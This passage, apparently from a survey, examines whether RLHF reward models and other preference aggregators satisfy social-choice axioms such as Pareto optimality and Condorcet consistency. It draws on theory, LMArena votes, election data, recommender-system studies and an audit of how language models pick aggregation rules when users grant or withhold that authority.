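Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Bradley-Terry, like many other convex losses, satisfies PO if the comparisons cover every direction evenly, all comparisons have the same length, and at least two people have weights that point in different directions. The guarantee extends to responses not in the data. With such even coverage, turning the reward's weights towards one person's weights always lowers that person's share of the loss. If the reward reversed a unanimous preference, training could lower the loss by turning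 its weights closer to everyone's at once, so that reward could not have been the best fit.

Engineers can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. If the lengths are unequal, Bradley-Terry can violate PO even when the directions are evenly spread. Covering the directions evenly is harder, because answers to real prompts are unlikely to differ evenly in every combination of several hundred features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for over-represented directions, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more, but they don't determine how many comparisons this would take.

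PMC still fails under these ideal conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy also question whether it is desirable here. With two groups of different weights, PMC requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, even if that group has only a 51 percent majority and a designer might prefer a mixture.

### Exceptions for individual options

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the weighted sum but add a separate correction, or slack, to each option's reward. For the three options on a line, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for b give rewards of 0 for a, 2.001 for b and 2 for c, so b can now come first.

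Slack alone could produce any ranking, so their method uses a single linear program to find the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. It keeps each weight between −1 and 1 and requires a margin of at least η between the two options in every pair it enforces. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, it orders the options by their number of majority defeats and drops only the verdicts that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference or a verdict in favour of a Condorcet winner. The corrected rewards therefore satisfy PO, PMC and Condorcet consistency on every profile, even if people's preferences aren't linear.

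For an even number of options, m, the total slack never needs to exceed ηm²/4, which is 2,500η for 100 options. Some profiles require at least half of that bound. These bounds are a poor measure of how well the features fit people's preferences, because the upper bound comes from setting every weight to zero and producing the whole ranking with slack, and the designer can make it as small as they like by choosing a small η.

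A more serious limitation is that a new response has no slack, so only the weights can score it. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises the weights for each pair they fail to order correctly on their own. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. The table gives the share of enforced preferences that the weights reversed without slack, for 500 questions at a time.

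| Features | All preferences: slack method | All preferences: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous only: slack method | Unanimous only: Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The result in the last row is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92 percent fewer violations, which Nasipuri and colleagues describe as a 16.12% reduction. They counted violations on the same preferences they used for fitting, so the result doesn't show how the method would do on new statements. They also limited Bradley-Terry's weights to between −1 and 1 and trained it for at most 100 steps, and either limit could have added violations.

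With fewer features, the slack method's advantage shrinks, and Bradley-Terry reverses fewer unanimous preferences than it does. A likely reason is that the slack method penalizes reversing a 5–0 preference the same as reversing a 3–2 one, whereas Bradley-Terry counts every vote. A designer who cares most about PO could increase the penalty for reversing unanimous preferences.

### Better features and hidden cycles

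Engineers could improve the features instead of correcting the rewards. To analyse what this can achieve, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true share of votes on every pair. They divide the difference into two parts. The "embedding loss" arises when two responses have the same features, so the model must give them the same score. The "agreement cost" arises when no set of scores fits the preferences that the features capture.

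Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. With only the first feature, the model can't distinguish the first response from the third, so it predicts an even split between them. With both features it can distinguish all three, but it still can't fit the cycle. To predict two-thirds in each contest, each response's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

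Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, so the best number of features depends on the data. They tested this on artificial preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

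The division into two parts is sound, but it isn't a reason to prefer coarse features. In the three-response example, the best fit gives all three the same score whether the model has one feature or two, so the total excess loss is 0.057 per comparison in both cases. More generally, if the richer features include all the information in the coarser ones, a flexible enough model can reproduce the old scores, so the best achievable loss can't rise. The intermediate minimum in the experiments probably comes from how the researchers fitted the scores or selected the features.

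The analysis is more useful for separating the failures that better features can fix from those they can't. A new feature can make it possible to satisfy PO when everyone prefers one of two responses with identical features, but it may only reveal a cycle if the majority preferences form one.

Dong and colleagues also warn that repeated training may not find a good balance. In their model, each round fits the features and rewards, then generates more high-reward responses for the next round. Neither kind of loss has to fall, and the process can settle only when all the remaining responses have equal rewards. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because any difference in reward changes the next round's responses. The warning applies to repeated rounds without a penalty for drifting from the base model, so it has little bearing on fitting a reward model once to a fixed dataset.

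### What this means for large reward models

Large reward models are less restricted than the ones in these theorems. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case and note that engineers often train the features together with the last layer. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

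The linear theorem is still somewhat relevant to a model whose features are trained. If training reaches a minimum of the loss, the last layer must be optimal for the final features, which is the case Ge and colleagues analyse. But training has also adjusted those features to reduce the loss. In the four-option example, it could have moved s′ away from s, or represented clarity in a way that the third person's dislike of detail didn't affect. The proofs show that bad features exist, but they don't show that training tends to produce them. They also assume that people's preferences are linear in the features, which nobody has shown for real annotators.

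A large reward model may have enough capacity to give almost every response in its training data its best-fitting score. On those responses it should behave much like unrestricted Bradley-Terry, following Borda's order and respecting unanimous preferences. Neither property is guaranteed for responses it has never seen, which are the ones that matter when a language model generates new text. The risk of losing these properties is greatest for a small trainable layer on top of fixed features, especially when most comparisons involve the same few disputed qualities.

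Engineers can test for the problem by setting aside pairs on which every annotator agreed, training the reward model on the rest, and counting how many of the held-out pairs it reverses. They should also record the size of each reversal, because a reward gap of 0.001 hardly changes the language model's output, while a gap of 0.47 can change it completely.

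## Do these failures occur with real preference data?

The failures in the earlier sections occur only when there is a majority cycle or when a Condorcet winner collects fewer votes in total than some rival. Large elections almost never produce a cycle. Small polls lack a Condorcet winner much more often, probably in part because of ties. Votes on language models depart from a single scale slightly more than chance would explain.

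### When each pair has one label

Xiao and colleagues prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training satisfies both PMC and Condorcet consistency if exactly one person compares each pair of responses to a prompt, as is common in practice. The result holds even if different people judge different pairs and the labels form a cycle.

When each pair has only one label, that label is also the majority verdict. Ordinary training is therefore the same as training on majority labels, and with a penalty on large scores, it produces scores that follow the Copeland order.

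PO and majority consistency still fail. Suppose the only labels on three responses are y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁. Every recorded comparison of y₁ with y₂ favours y₁, but the labels are symmetrical, so all three responses get the same reward. Majority consistency hardly applies here, because a person who has judged one pair hasn't said which response is their favourite.

Xiao and colleagues offer the theorem to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many axioms. They ran no experiments, and they call the consistency "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. More fundamentally, the theorem concerns the recorded labels, which can differ greatly from the population's opinions.

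A calculation that isn't in their paper shows how much. In the five-person colour profile, blue beats red and green by 3 to 2, and everyone prefers red to green. For each pair, draw one of the five people at random and record their preference:

- Blue beats both other colours with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- Red beats both with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.
- The labels form a cycle (blue over red, red over green, green over blue) with probability 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24.

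Training always satisfies the theorem, but it ranks blue, the population's Condorcet winner, first in only 36 percent of cases, and ranks red first more often. If engineers instead took the majority of five random votes on each pair, blue would win 47 percent of the time. With 25 votes on each pair, it would win 72 percent.

One person might also label all the pairs for a prompt. An OpenAI paper that Xiao and colleagues quote describes giving each labeller four to nine responses to rank. A single ranking can't contain a cycle, and its Condorcet winner is that person's favourite. Blue would then win 60 percent of the time and red 40 percent. On any one prompt, this is random dictatorship, which isn't Condorcet-consistent for the population.

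The guarantee also assumes that training fits each prompt separately. A real reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so it learns from thousands of similar comparisons. Suppose many prompts have a red-like, a blue-like and a green-like answer, with one random label on each pair. Across these prompts, blue wins about 60 percent of its comparisons with red and about 60 percent with green, while red wins all of its comparisons with green. A model that generalises from these labels is fitted to nearly the same proportions as if many people had judged a single prompt, so its scores move back towards the Borda order, with red first. The theorem describes a model that memorises every label, but developers want reward models that generalise.

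### Why small panels produce cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With n responses and at least three labellers, the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂. This holds if every ranking is equally likely (impartial culture). It also holds under the Luce model, which gives each response a weight, as long as the weights stay within fixed limits as n grows. In this model, each labeller builds a ranking from the top down, repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight.

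A Condorcet winner can exist even when lower-ranked responses form a cycle, but Liu and colleagues show that winners also become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, the chance that a winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. With a large odd number of labellers, the chance eventually falls almost as fast as 1/n. For three responses, they estimate by simulation that about 6 percent of all possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a cycle.

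They conclude that reward models can't fully represent human preferences. This is true of the panels in their theorem, but it doesn't follow for the population the panels are drawn from. Under the Luce model, the share of a large population that prefers response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is a Bradley-Terry model, so the population has no cycle and a reward model can represent it perfectly. Cycles arise in the panels because few people rank many responses of similar appeal. Impartial culture is the extreme case, in which the population is evenly split on every pair and any majority in a panel is due only to who happened to take part.

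The theorem is a good reason to distrust the majorities of a five-person panel on a hundred responses, but finding out whether the public itself has cyclic preferences requires data.

### Elections and polls

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Contests | Share with a Condorcet winner | Average number of voters |
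|---|---|---|---|
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.6% | 33 (polls with a winner) |
| American elections | 538 | 99.6% | 70,794 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% | 5,125 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% | 48,475 |

The internet polls come from a free website, the Condorcet Internet Voting Service. They are closer than political elections to the work of a group recommender or an annotation panel, since those with a Condorcet winner had nine options and 33 voters on average. But 26 percent is only an upper limit on how often the leading options form a cycle, because a single tie is also enough to stop the leading option from being a Condorcet winner, and two options can easily tie when an even number of people vote.

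*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) distinguishes ties from cycles as reasons an election can lack a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head-to-head. Its "elections" include data such as Tour de France results and rankings of cities. Of these elections, 86 percent have a Condorcet winner. Another 8 percent have only an unbeaten option, which ties at least one other and loses to none. In the remaining 6 percent, every option loses to another, so the majority preferences must contain a cycle. Ties therefore account for more than half of the elections without a Condorcet winner. Only 37 percent of the city rankings have a Condorcet winner, while 28 percent have just an unbeaten option and 35 percent have neither.

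The two American elections without a Condorcet winner were both close. In a 2021 council race in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight people who ranked Worlobah just above Arab had swapped them, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that Minneapolis voters couldn't rank all five candidates, and that the cycle might have disappeared if they could have. It identifies the Oakland election as the first documented one without a Condorcet winner where voters could rank every candidate. Resnick beat Manigo by 557 votes in that election, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

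Todd and Volić also compared rules on the 16 American and Scottish elections that had no Condorcet winner. Apart from ties, minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze picked the same candidate every time. Todd and Volić's own method, which adapts the PageRank algorithm for ranking web pages, agreed with those three rules in only six of the 16 elections, so the choice of a Condorcet rule can matter when a cycle occurs.

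### Votes on language models

Public leaderboards are a large source of human judgements about language models. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes cover many kinds of prompt, and a Condorcet winner here is a model rather than a response to one prompt.

A Condorcet winner can exist even if the data don't fit a simple scale. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) selected a set of models from an Arena dataset. Voters preferred GPT-4 to every other model in that set, although the votes violated several stricter conditions that researchers often assume.

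*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tests whether such departures are larger than chance would produce. It starts with 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, drops the ties (31 percent of the votes), and keeps only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. A further step to keep the models connected leaves 15,001 votes on 32 models, covering 74 of the 496 possible pairs.

They then calculated the log-odds of one model beating the other for each pair. If one score per model explained every result, A's log-odds of beating C would equal A's log-odds of beating B plus B's log-odds of beating C. But part of the variation was cyclic, so no set of scores could reproduce it. This part made up 4.2 percent of the total, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations that contained only sampling noise. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

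The effect is therefore probably real, but it is small. After allowing for noise, using one score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, and a vote can carry at most one bit. The 4.2 percent is also not a count of majority cycles, because the log-odds can fail to add up even when the majorities form a consistent ranking. This happens, for example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 60 to 40. The researchers note that pooling votes from different prompts and annotators can also create the pattern.

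Votes also depart from Bradley-Terry when the models are closely related. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses 1.8 million Arena votes and finds that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores imply, and votes between different models from one lab are 1.12 times as decisive. A likely explanation is that voters who see two similar answers decide on the few details that differ. A correction with four to six extra parameters removes about half of the error in the odds between related models but barely changes the order of the leaderboard. On this evidence, Bradley-Terry is less accurate about how often one model beats another than about which should rank higher.

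Some apparent cycles disappear as the data grow. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a social deduction game. The full results contain no cycle, and every ranking method the researchers compared gives the same order. Cycles appeared when the researchers used fewer games. These data are game results rather than human preferences, but a small sample of annotators can produce false cycles in the same way.

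Cycles are easier to find when the "voters" are criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output, as possible voters on language models. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for such models. It had many chances to find one, because it tried all 20 sets of three measures and looked for a cycle among any three models. But measures like speed and accuracy conflict for good reasons, and more data won't make them agree. A designer who combines several principles should be more prepared for cycles than one who polls a large public.

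### Mistake or disagreement?

A cycle in the labels may also come from one inconsistent judge rather than from disagreement between people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers to questions and measured how often each model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o did this in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 percent.

Many developers treat cycles as errors to remove. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters AI judgements on the assumption that most cycles are random mistakes, though it acknowledges that some preferences really are cyclic. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a series of reward models, found cycles in near ties, in subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and where groups of annotators disagreed. It corrects or gives less weight to labels that contradict a reward model based on human-verified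 data.

Removing cycles from the data can fix errors, but it also hides real disagreement. A reward model gives each response one score, so its scores must contradict at least one label in any cycle, even if every label correctly records what most people prefer. Measuring how often the public's preferences are cyclic requires collecting several opinions on each pair and counting the cycles before cleaning the data.

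CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people rank four responses to each prompt, is well suited to counting majority cycles. One person's ranking can't contain a cycle, so any majority cycle must come from differences between people. Researchers would still need to resample each prompt's raters to see which cycles depend on one or two of them.

### When the mix of people changes

Even a clear Condorcet winner may depend on who voted. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented example of three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80 percent to 20. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, all by the same margin. Model 1 is therefore the Condorcet winner among English speakers, while Spanish speakers'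 preferences form a cycle.

If 51 percent of users speak English, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 in the pooled votes and is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always picks it. At 49 percent, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery picks each of them with probability 49.5 percent and model 2 with probability 1 percent. This two-point change in the mix of users roughly halves model 1's probability, even though no user's preferences have changed.

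Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust lottery" to limit this sensitivity. It maximises the worst-case win rate against any rival over a range of possible populations. The designer sets ρ, the share of the population that might move from some groups to others. With ρ = 0 the rule is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with ρ = 1 it covers every mix, including one made up entirely of a single group. Like the ordinary lottery, it can be computed by linear programming.

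In the example, full robustness gives model 1 a probability of 2/3 and model 2 a probability of 1/3. The table shows the lowest win rate of each of three policies against any model.

| Policy | Among English speakers | Among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Always model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Each model a third of the time | 30% | 50% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2, but model 2 still gets a share because it does well against model 3, which beats model 1 among Spanish speakers.

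This protection means giving up Condorcet consistency on the pooled votes. If 90 percent of users speak English, model 1 is the Condorcet winner of the pooled votes by a wide margin, but with ρ = 1 the robust lottery picks another model a third of the time. Its weaker guarantee is that a model gets probability 1 if it never loses to a rival in any population under consideration and beats each rival in at least one. Adding inferior copies of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities, so the rule keeps one of the main advantages of maximal lotteries.

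Khalaf and colleagues then applied the method to 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, dividing the votes by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). On the pooled votes, the ordinary lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

They also report "reversal rates" of 42 to 47 percent for the five most divided pairs of models. These rates are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. The rate is the chance that two randomly drawn votes on a pair come from language groups with opposite majorities, so it can't exceed 50 percent and ignores how large those majorities are. For the most divided pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, a majority of the 54 English votes favored one model, while majorities of the 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes favored the other. If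 all four groups were really evenly split on a pair, the English majority would still oppose the other three about one time in eight, so a few such reversals are to be expected among 253 pairs.

The tests on held-out votes are more convincing. Khalaf and colleagues computed the lotteries from 80 percent of the votes and measured win rates on the rest. As ρ rose, the worst-served group did better and the best-served group did slightly worse, both on LMArena and HUMAINE, a dataset they divided by annotators' ethnic group. On LMArena, the gap between training and held-out win rates also fell from about 6 percentage points to 2. Some of the benefit may therefore come from spreading the choice over several good models, which makes it less sensitive to noise, rather than from lasting differences between groups.

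A system that knows which group a user belongs to may not need to compromise between groups. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* proposes learning a separate lottery for each kind of prompt or user, and corrects for people in each context having compared only some of the models. This avoids giving Spanish speakers a compromise designed partly for English speakers, but each lottery is based on fewer votes.

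### How often would the chosen response change?

A designer deciding whether to replace a Borda-like method needs to know how often the replacement would choose something different. In the real-world elections described above, every rule tested picked the Condorcet winner at least 88 percent of the time when there was one, so switching from any of these rules to a Condorcet-consistent one would have changed the result in at most 12 percent of those cases.

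Borda can miss a Condorcet winner only when one of that option's contests is fairly close. With m options, Borda always chooses a Condorcet winner that gets more than (m − 1)/m of the votes against every rival, which is 75 percent for four responses. Such margins may be uncommon on subjective questions, so this guarantee covers only the most clear-cut cases. Still, it means the two methods differ mainly where a modest change in the panel could also change the result.

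A direct test on language models would be to train two reward models on the same judgements, one on the individual votes (Borda) and the other on majority labels (Copeland), and count the prompts on which their top responses differ. The test would also need a baseline, because models trained by the same method on different panels of annotators will sometimes differ too. If the Borda and Copeland models differ on 10 percent of prompts, but models trained on two random halves of the annotators differ on 20 percent under either method, a larger panel would probably improve the model more than a new aggregation rule.

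## How do Condorcet-consistent rules fare in recommender systems?

Recommender systems combine preferences in several places, and the majority's preference should carry more weight in some of them than in others. Majority-based rules work well for merging the results of several search engines. When people choose something together, the published comparisons show no clear advantage for these rules over averaging everyone's ratings, and in a group of two the rules seldom settle the choice.

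### Who the voters are

| Task | Voters | What a majority provides |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting one person's taste from other people's (collaborative filtering) | Other users | Evidence about that person's taste |
| Choosing for a group | The people who will share the film or meal | A claim on the outcome |
| Merging several ranked lists | Algorithms or search engines | Evidence about which items are good |
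| Balancing stakeholders | Software agents for users, sellers and fairness goals | Little by itself, because the designer decides how many agents there are |

Group recommendation is the only case where the voters also receive the result. If three of five friends prefer one film to another, they have a reason to object when the system picks the other, whereas a system that overrules three of five algorithms wrongs nobody. Collaborative filtering doesn't need to respect majorities either. Recommending jazz to an opera lover is a bad prediction even if most similar users like jazz.

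### Predicting one person's taste

Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, asked which methods of collaborative filtering satisfy conditions like Arrow's. They set four:

- The method predicts a rating for every title that somebody has rated, whatever the ratings are.
- If all the other users rate one unseen title above another, so does the prediction.
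- The predicted order of two unseen titles depends only on how other people rated those two, and on everyone's ratings of the titles the user has already rated.
- If someone stretches or shifts their rating scale, for example by scoring out of 100 instead of 10, the predicted order stays the same.

They prove that, with three or more unseen titles, the only way to satisfy all four conditions is to copy one other user's ranking of those titles. The user's existing ratings can show which other people have similar tastes. With those ratings fixed, the method has to combine other people's rankings of the unseen titles into one, and Arrow's theorem then requires a dictator, a person whose ranking the method copies. The system can choose a different dictator for each user. If the dictator hasn't rated some of the titles, the system uses another person's ratings for those.

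A dictator is less objectionable here than in an election, because the recommendation affects only the user who receives it. The drawback is lower accuracy, because the system ignores other people's ratings that might have helped. GroupLens and Ringo, two early systems, instead predicted a user's rating as an average of other people's ratings, weighted by their similarity to the user. Pennock and colleagues prove that a weighted average is the only possible form if the last condition is weakened. The weaker condition still lets people differ in how generously they rate, but it requires a one-point gap to mean the same for everyone.

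Suppose three equally similar users rate two titles, x and y. The first gives x a 9 and y a 5, while the other two each give x a 6 and y a 7. The average favours x, by 7 to 6.3, although two of the three users prefer y. If the first user spread their scores less widely, giving x a 6 and y a 5, the average would favour y. A majority vote picks y in both cases. That is an advantage if the 9 reflects only a habit of giving extreme scores, and a drawback if it reflects a strong preference.

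Majority voting on each pair can produce a cycle, which no set of predicted ratings can represent. Pennock and colleagues describe a 1999 algorithm by Cohen, Schapire and Singer that first compares titles pair by pair. This stage satisfies all four conditions, but its result may be cyclic. The second stage searches for the closest ranking without cycles, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

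The unanimity condition is also less compelling for predictions than for group decisions. Methods that use correlations can violate it by giving negative weight to people whose tastes are opposite to the user's. If everyone in the database likes what the user hates, reversing their unanimous preference may give the best prediction, but it would make no sense to reverse it if the same people were choosing a film to watch together.

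### Merging search results

In early 2001 there were at least 24 general-purpose search engines, all vulnerable to spam, meaning pages whose creators had manipulated the rankings to move them up. In *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues proposed combining the engines' lists with a rule that satisfies an extended Condorcet criterion. If the pages divide into two groups, and a majority of the engines prefers every page in one group to every page in the other, the merged list must put the whole preferred group first.

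This keeps spam low in the combined ranking if the majority of engines agrees with the majority of human evaluators on every pair of pages. A page that fools fewer than half the engines then loses the majority vote against every good page and ranks below them all. The protection fails if one trick works on most engines, which is a real danger when engines use similar methods. Dwork and colleagues accept this limit because, they argue, no way of combining the lists could defeat the spam in that case.

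Kemeny's rule satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion, but "Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web" shows that it is NP-hard to compute even for four lists. The paper therefore introduces local Kemenization, a quick way to repair a merged list from any other method. It takes the pages in order from the top, adds each one to the bottom of a new list, and moves it up as long as a majority prefers it to the page directly above.

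In the five-person colour profile, Borda's ranking is red, blue, green. The procedure places red, adds blue, and moves blue above red because three of the five people prefer it. Green stays at the bottom because nobody prefers it to red, so the result is the majority's ranking of blue, red, green. But the repair doesn't always find Kemeny's ranking. In the nine-voter profile, it leaves the ranking c, a, b unchanged because one majority prefers c to a and another prefers a to b. That ranking has 14 disagreements with the voters, while Kemeny's has 10.

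Dwork and colleagues tested several methods on the top 100 results from seven search engines for 38 queries, such as "lyme disease" and "vintage cars". Two of the methods simulate a surfer who moves randomly between pages, tending towards higher-ranked ones. In the first, which generalises Copeland's rule, the surfer moves to a randomly chosen page if it ranks above the current page in most of the lists that include both. In the second, which generalises Borda's rule, each move depends on one randomly chosen list. Both methods rank pages by how often the surfer visits them. The table shows the average disagreement between the merged list and the engines' lists, on a scale from 0 to 1.

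| Method | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.221 | 0.214 |
| Random surfer based on Borda | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| Footrule | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Random surfer based on Copeland | 0.105 | 0.104 |

The paper reports that the Copeland-based method beats Borda "by a huge margin". But the Borda-based surfer closes most of that gap, so missing data probably explains more of the gap than the difference between Borda and Copeland does. About two-thirds of the pages appeared in only one engine's list, and plain Borda has to give points to pages that an engine never ranked. The measure also favours majority-based methods, because it counts the disagreements that Kemeny's rule minimises. Enforcing the extended Condorcet criterion on a finished list reduced disagreement by only 1 to 3 percent.

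The evidence on spam is anecdotal, as the researchers say. They picked nine pages they considered spam and checked where each ended up. One page, which three engines had ranked 4th, 41st and 43rd, came 63rd in the Copeland-based list after the repair.

Recommenders face the same task when they merge lists from several algorithms. *Is Rank Aggregation Effective in Recommender Systems?* compares supervised methods, which learn how to combine lists from examples of what users liked, with unsupervised ones, which don't need examples. When the input lists were good and similar, the two kinds did about equally well, so the unsupervised methods were enough. This is unsurprising, because lists that agree on most pairs leave few disagreements to resolve.

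When the lists differ, an equal vote for each algorithm is hard to defend. Three versions of one mediocre algorithm can outvote two better ones, and under a Condorcet-consistent rule they will do so on every pair of items where the three agree. A supervised method can learn to give them less weight. Algorithms have no right to equal treatment, so a designer can also weight their votes by accuracy.

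### Choosing for a group

The commonest strategies for groups use ratings instead of majorities. "Average" picks the option with the highest mean rating, and "least misery" picks the one whose lowest rating is highest. Suppose three friends rate three films from 0 to 10:

| Film | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6.7 | 3 |
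| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Film A beats each of the others by 2 to 1, so every Condorcet-consistent rule picks it. The average rule picks B, and the least-misery rule picks C.

Picking A ignores how much friend 3 dislikes it, because the majority contests use only the fact that friend 3 ranks it last. Picking B assumes that friend 3's 10 means the same as anyone else's 10. Picking C gives each person something close to a veto, which is easy to abuse. A friend can get their favourite film by giving every other film a 0, as long as nobody else gives the favourite a 0.

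One way to compare the strategies is by how well they predict what real groups choose. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) used data on 282 people in 79 groups of up to five, recruited at several European universities. Each person first ranked or rated ten travel destinations alone. The groups then met face to face and agreed on one destination to visit together.

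The researchers calculated group scores under six strategies, including average, least misery and Copeland, and used two methods to predict each group's choice of destination from them. One method picked the destination with the highest score. The other trained a statistical model on the scores and choices of some groups and used it to predict the choices of the rest. The trained model did better under every strategy. It did best with average scores, where it was right almost half the time, compared with one time in ten for random guessing.

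Copeland therefore gave the trained model less useful information than averaging did, but the test favoured averaging. In 55 of the 79 groups, people had ranked the destinations instead of rating them. The researchers turned each ranking into scores from 10 down to 1, then squared all the scores to emphasise favourites. For these groups, "average" was a points system like Borda's, with 100 points for first place, 81 for second and so on. Copeland could not benefit from the extra emphasis because its scores don't change when every rating is squared.

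Copeland also works poorly for small groups. In a group of four, many contests end 2 to 2, which leaves several options with similar scores. When Emamgholizadeh and colleagues used the scores directly, they broke ties for first place at random, and a random pick is often wrong.

Even a rule that perfectly predicted a group's choices could be a poor guide to what the group ought to choose, because the group may just be following its most talkative member. The researchers suggest using their predictions partly to find similar options that would be fairer. The study shows how groups tend to decide, with little sign that they look for Condorcet winners, but it doesn't show that an average would be fairer to them.

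In a broader comparison, Ceh-Varela, Cao and Lauw tested ten ways of combining members' preferences on several real datasets and also report that averaging gave the best results. Tests like this can favour averaging if they judge a recommendation by the members' mean satisfaction, because averaging aims to maximise that mean. A study that counted how many groups would vote to replace the recommendation would favour Condorcet-consistent rules.

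The case for averages is stronger when the system has to predict the members' ratings. Suppose it predicts that two of three friends would rate film A at 4.01 and film B at 4.00, and that the third would rate A at 1 and B at 5. The majority prefers A, but only because of two differences far smaller than the likely error in the predictions. An average gives such differences almost no weight. A designer who wants to use majority rule should first treat predictions this close as ties, which here would leave one vote for B and none for A.

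### When the group has two members

With only two people, one option beats another only if both prefer it, or if one prefers it and the other is indifferent. A Condorcet winner must therefore be first, or tied for first, in both people's rankings. If two people ranked ten options independently and at random, they would share a favourite only one time in ten, and Condorcet consistency would allow any choice the rest of the time.

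Du's August 2026 audit shows what language models do with that freedom. Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 2,000 profiles, each containing two people's ratings of five options. Half the profiles were made up and half came from MovieLens. In 1,200 of them, adding the ratings picks a different option from least misery. None of these 1,200 has a Condorcet winner. If one option beat all the others, neither person would rate any other option higher, so it would have both the highest total and the highest minimum, and both rules would pick it.

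One of the made-up profiles, with options A to E, illustrates the conflict. One person rates them 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the other rates them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. Option C has the highest total, 10, while D has the best minimum, 4. The two people disagree about C and D, so those two tie. A Copeland rule that subtracts losses from wins would pick D, because D beats A, B and E while C beats only A, even though no majority prefers D to C.

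Du varied who had the authority to choose the rule. When the prompt didn't mention this authority, the models nearly always committed to a single option in the conflict cases. When the user said that the model should not decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, GPT committed once in 1,200 cases and the others never did. The models nearly always explained which option each rule would lead to and asked the user to choose. When the user told the model to choose a reasonable method, all three committed every time.

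The models made different choices when told to choose. The table shows how often each model picked the option with the highest total when it committed to an answer. Nearly all the other choices matched the least misery rule.

| Ratings and instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up, nothing said about the rule | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Made up, model told to choose | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
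| MovieLens, nothing said about the rule | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
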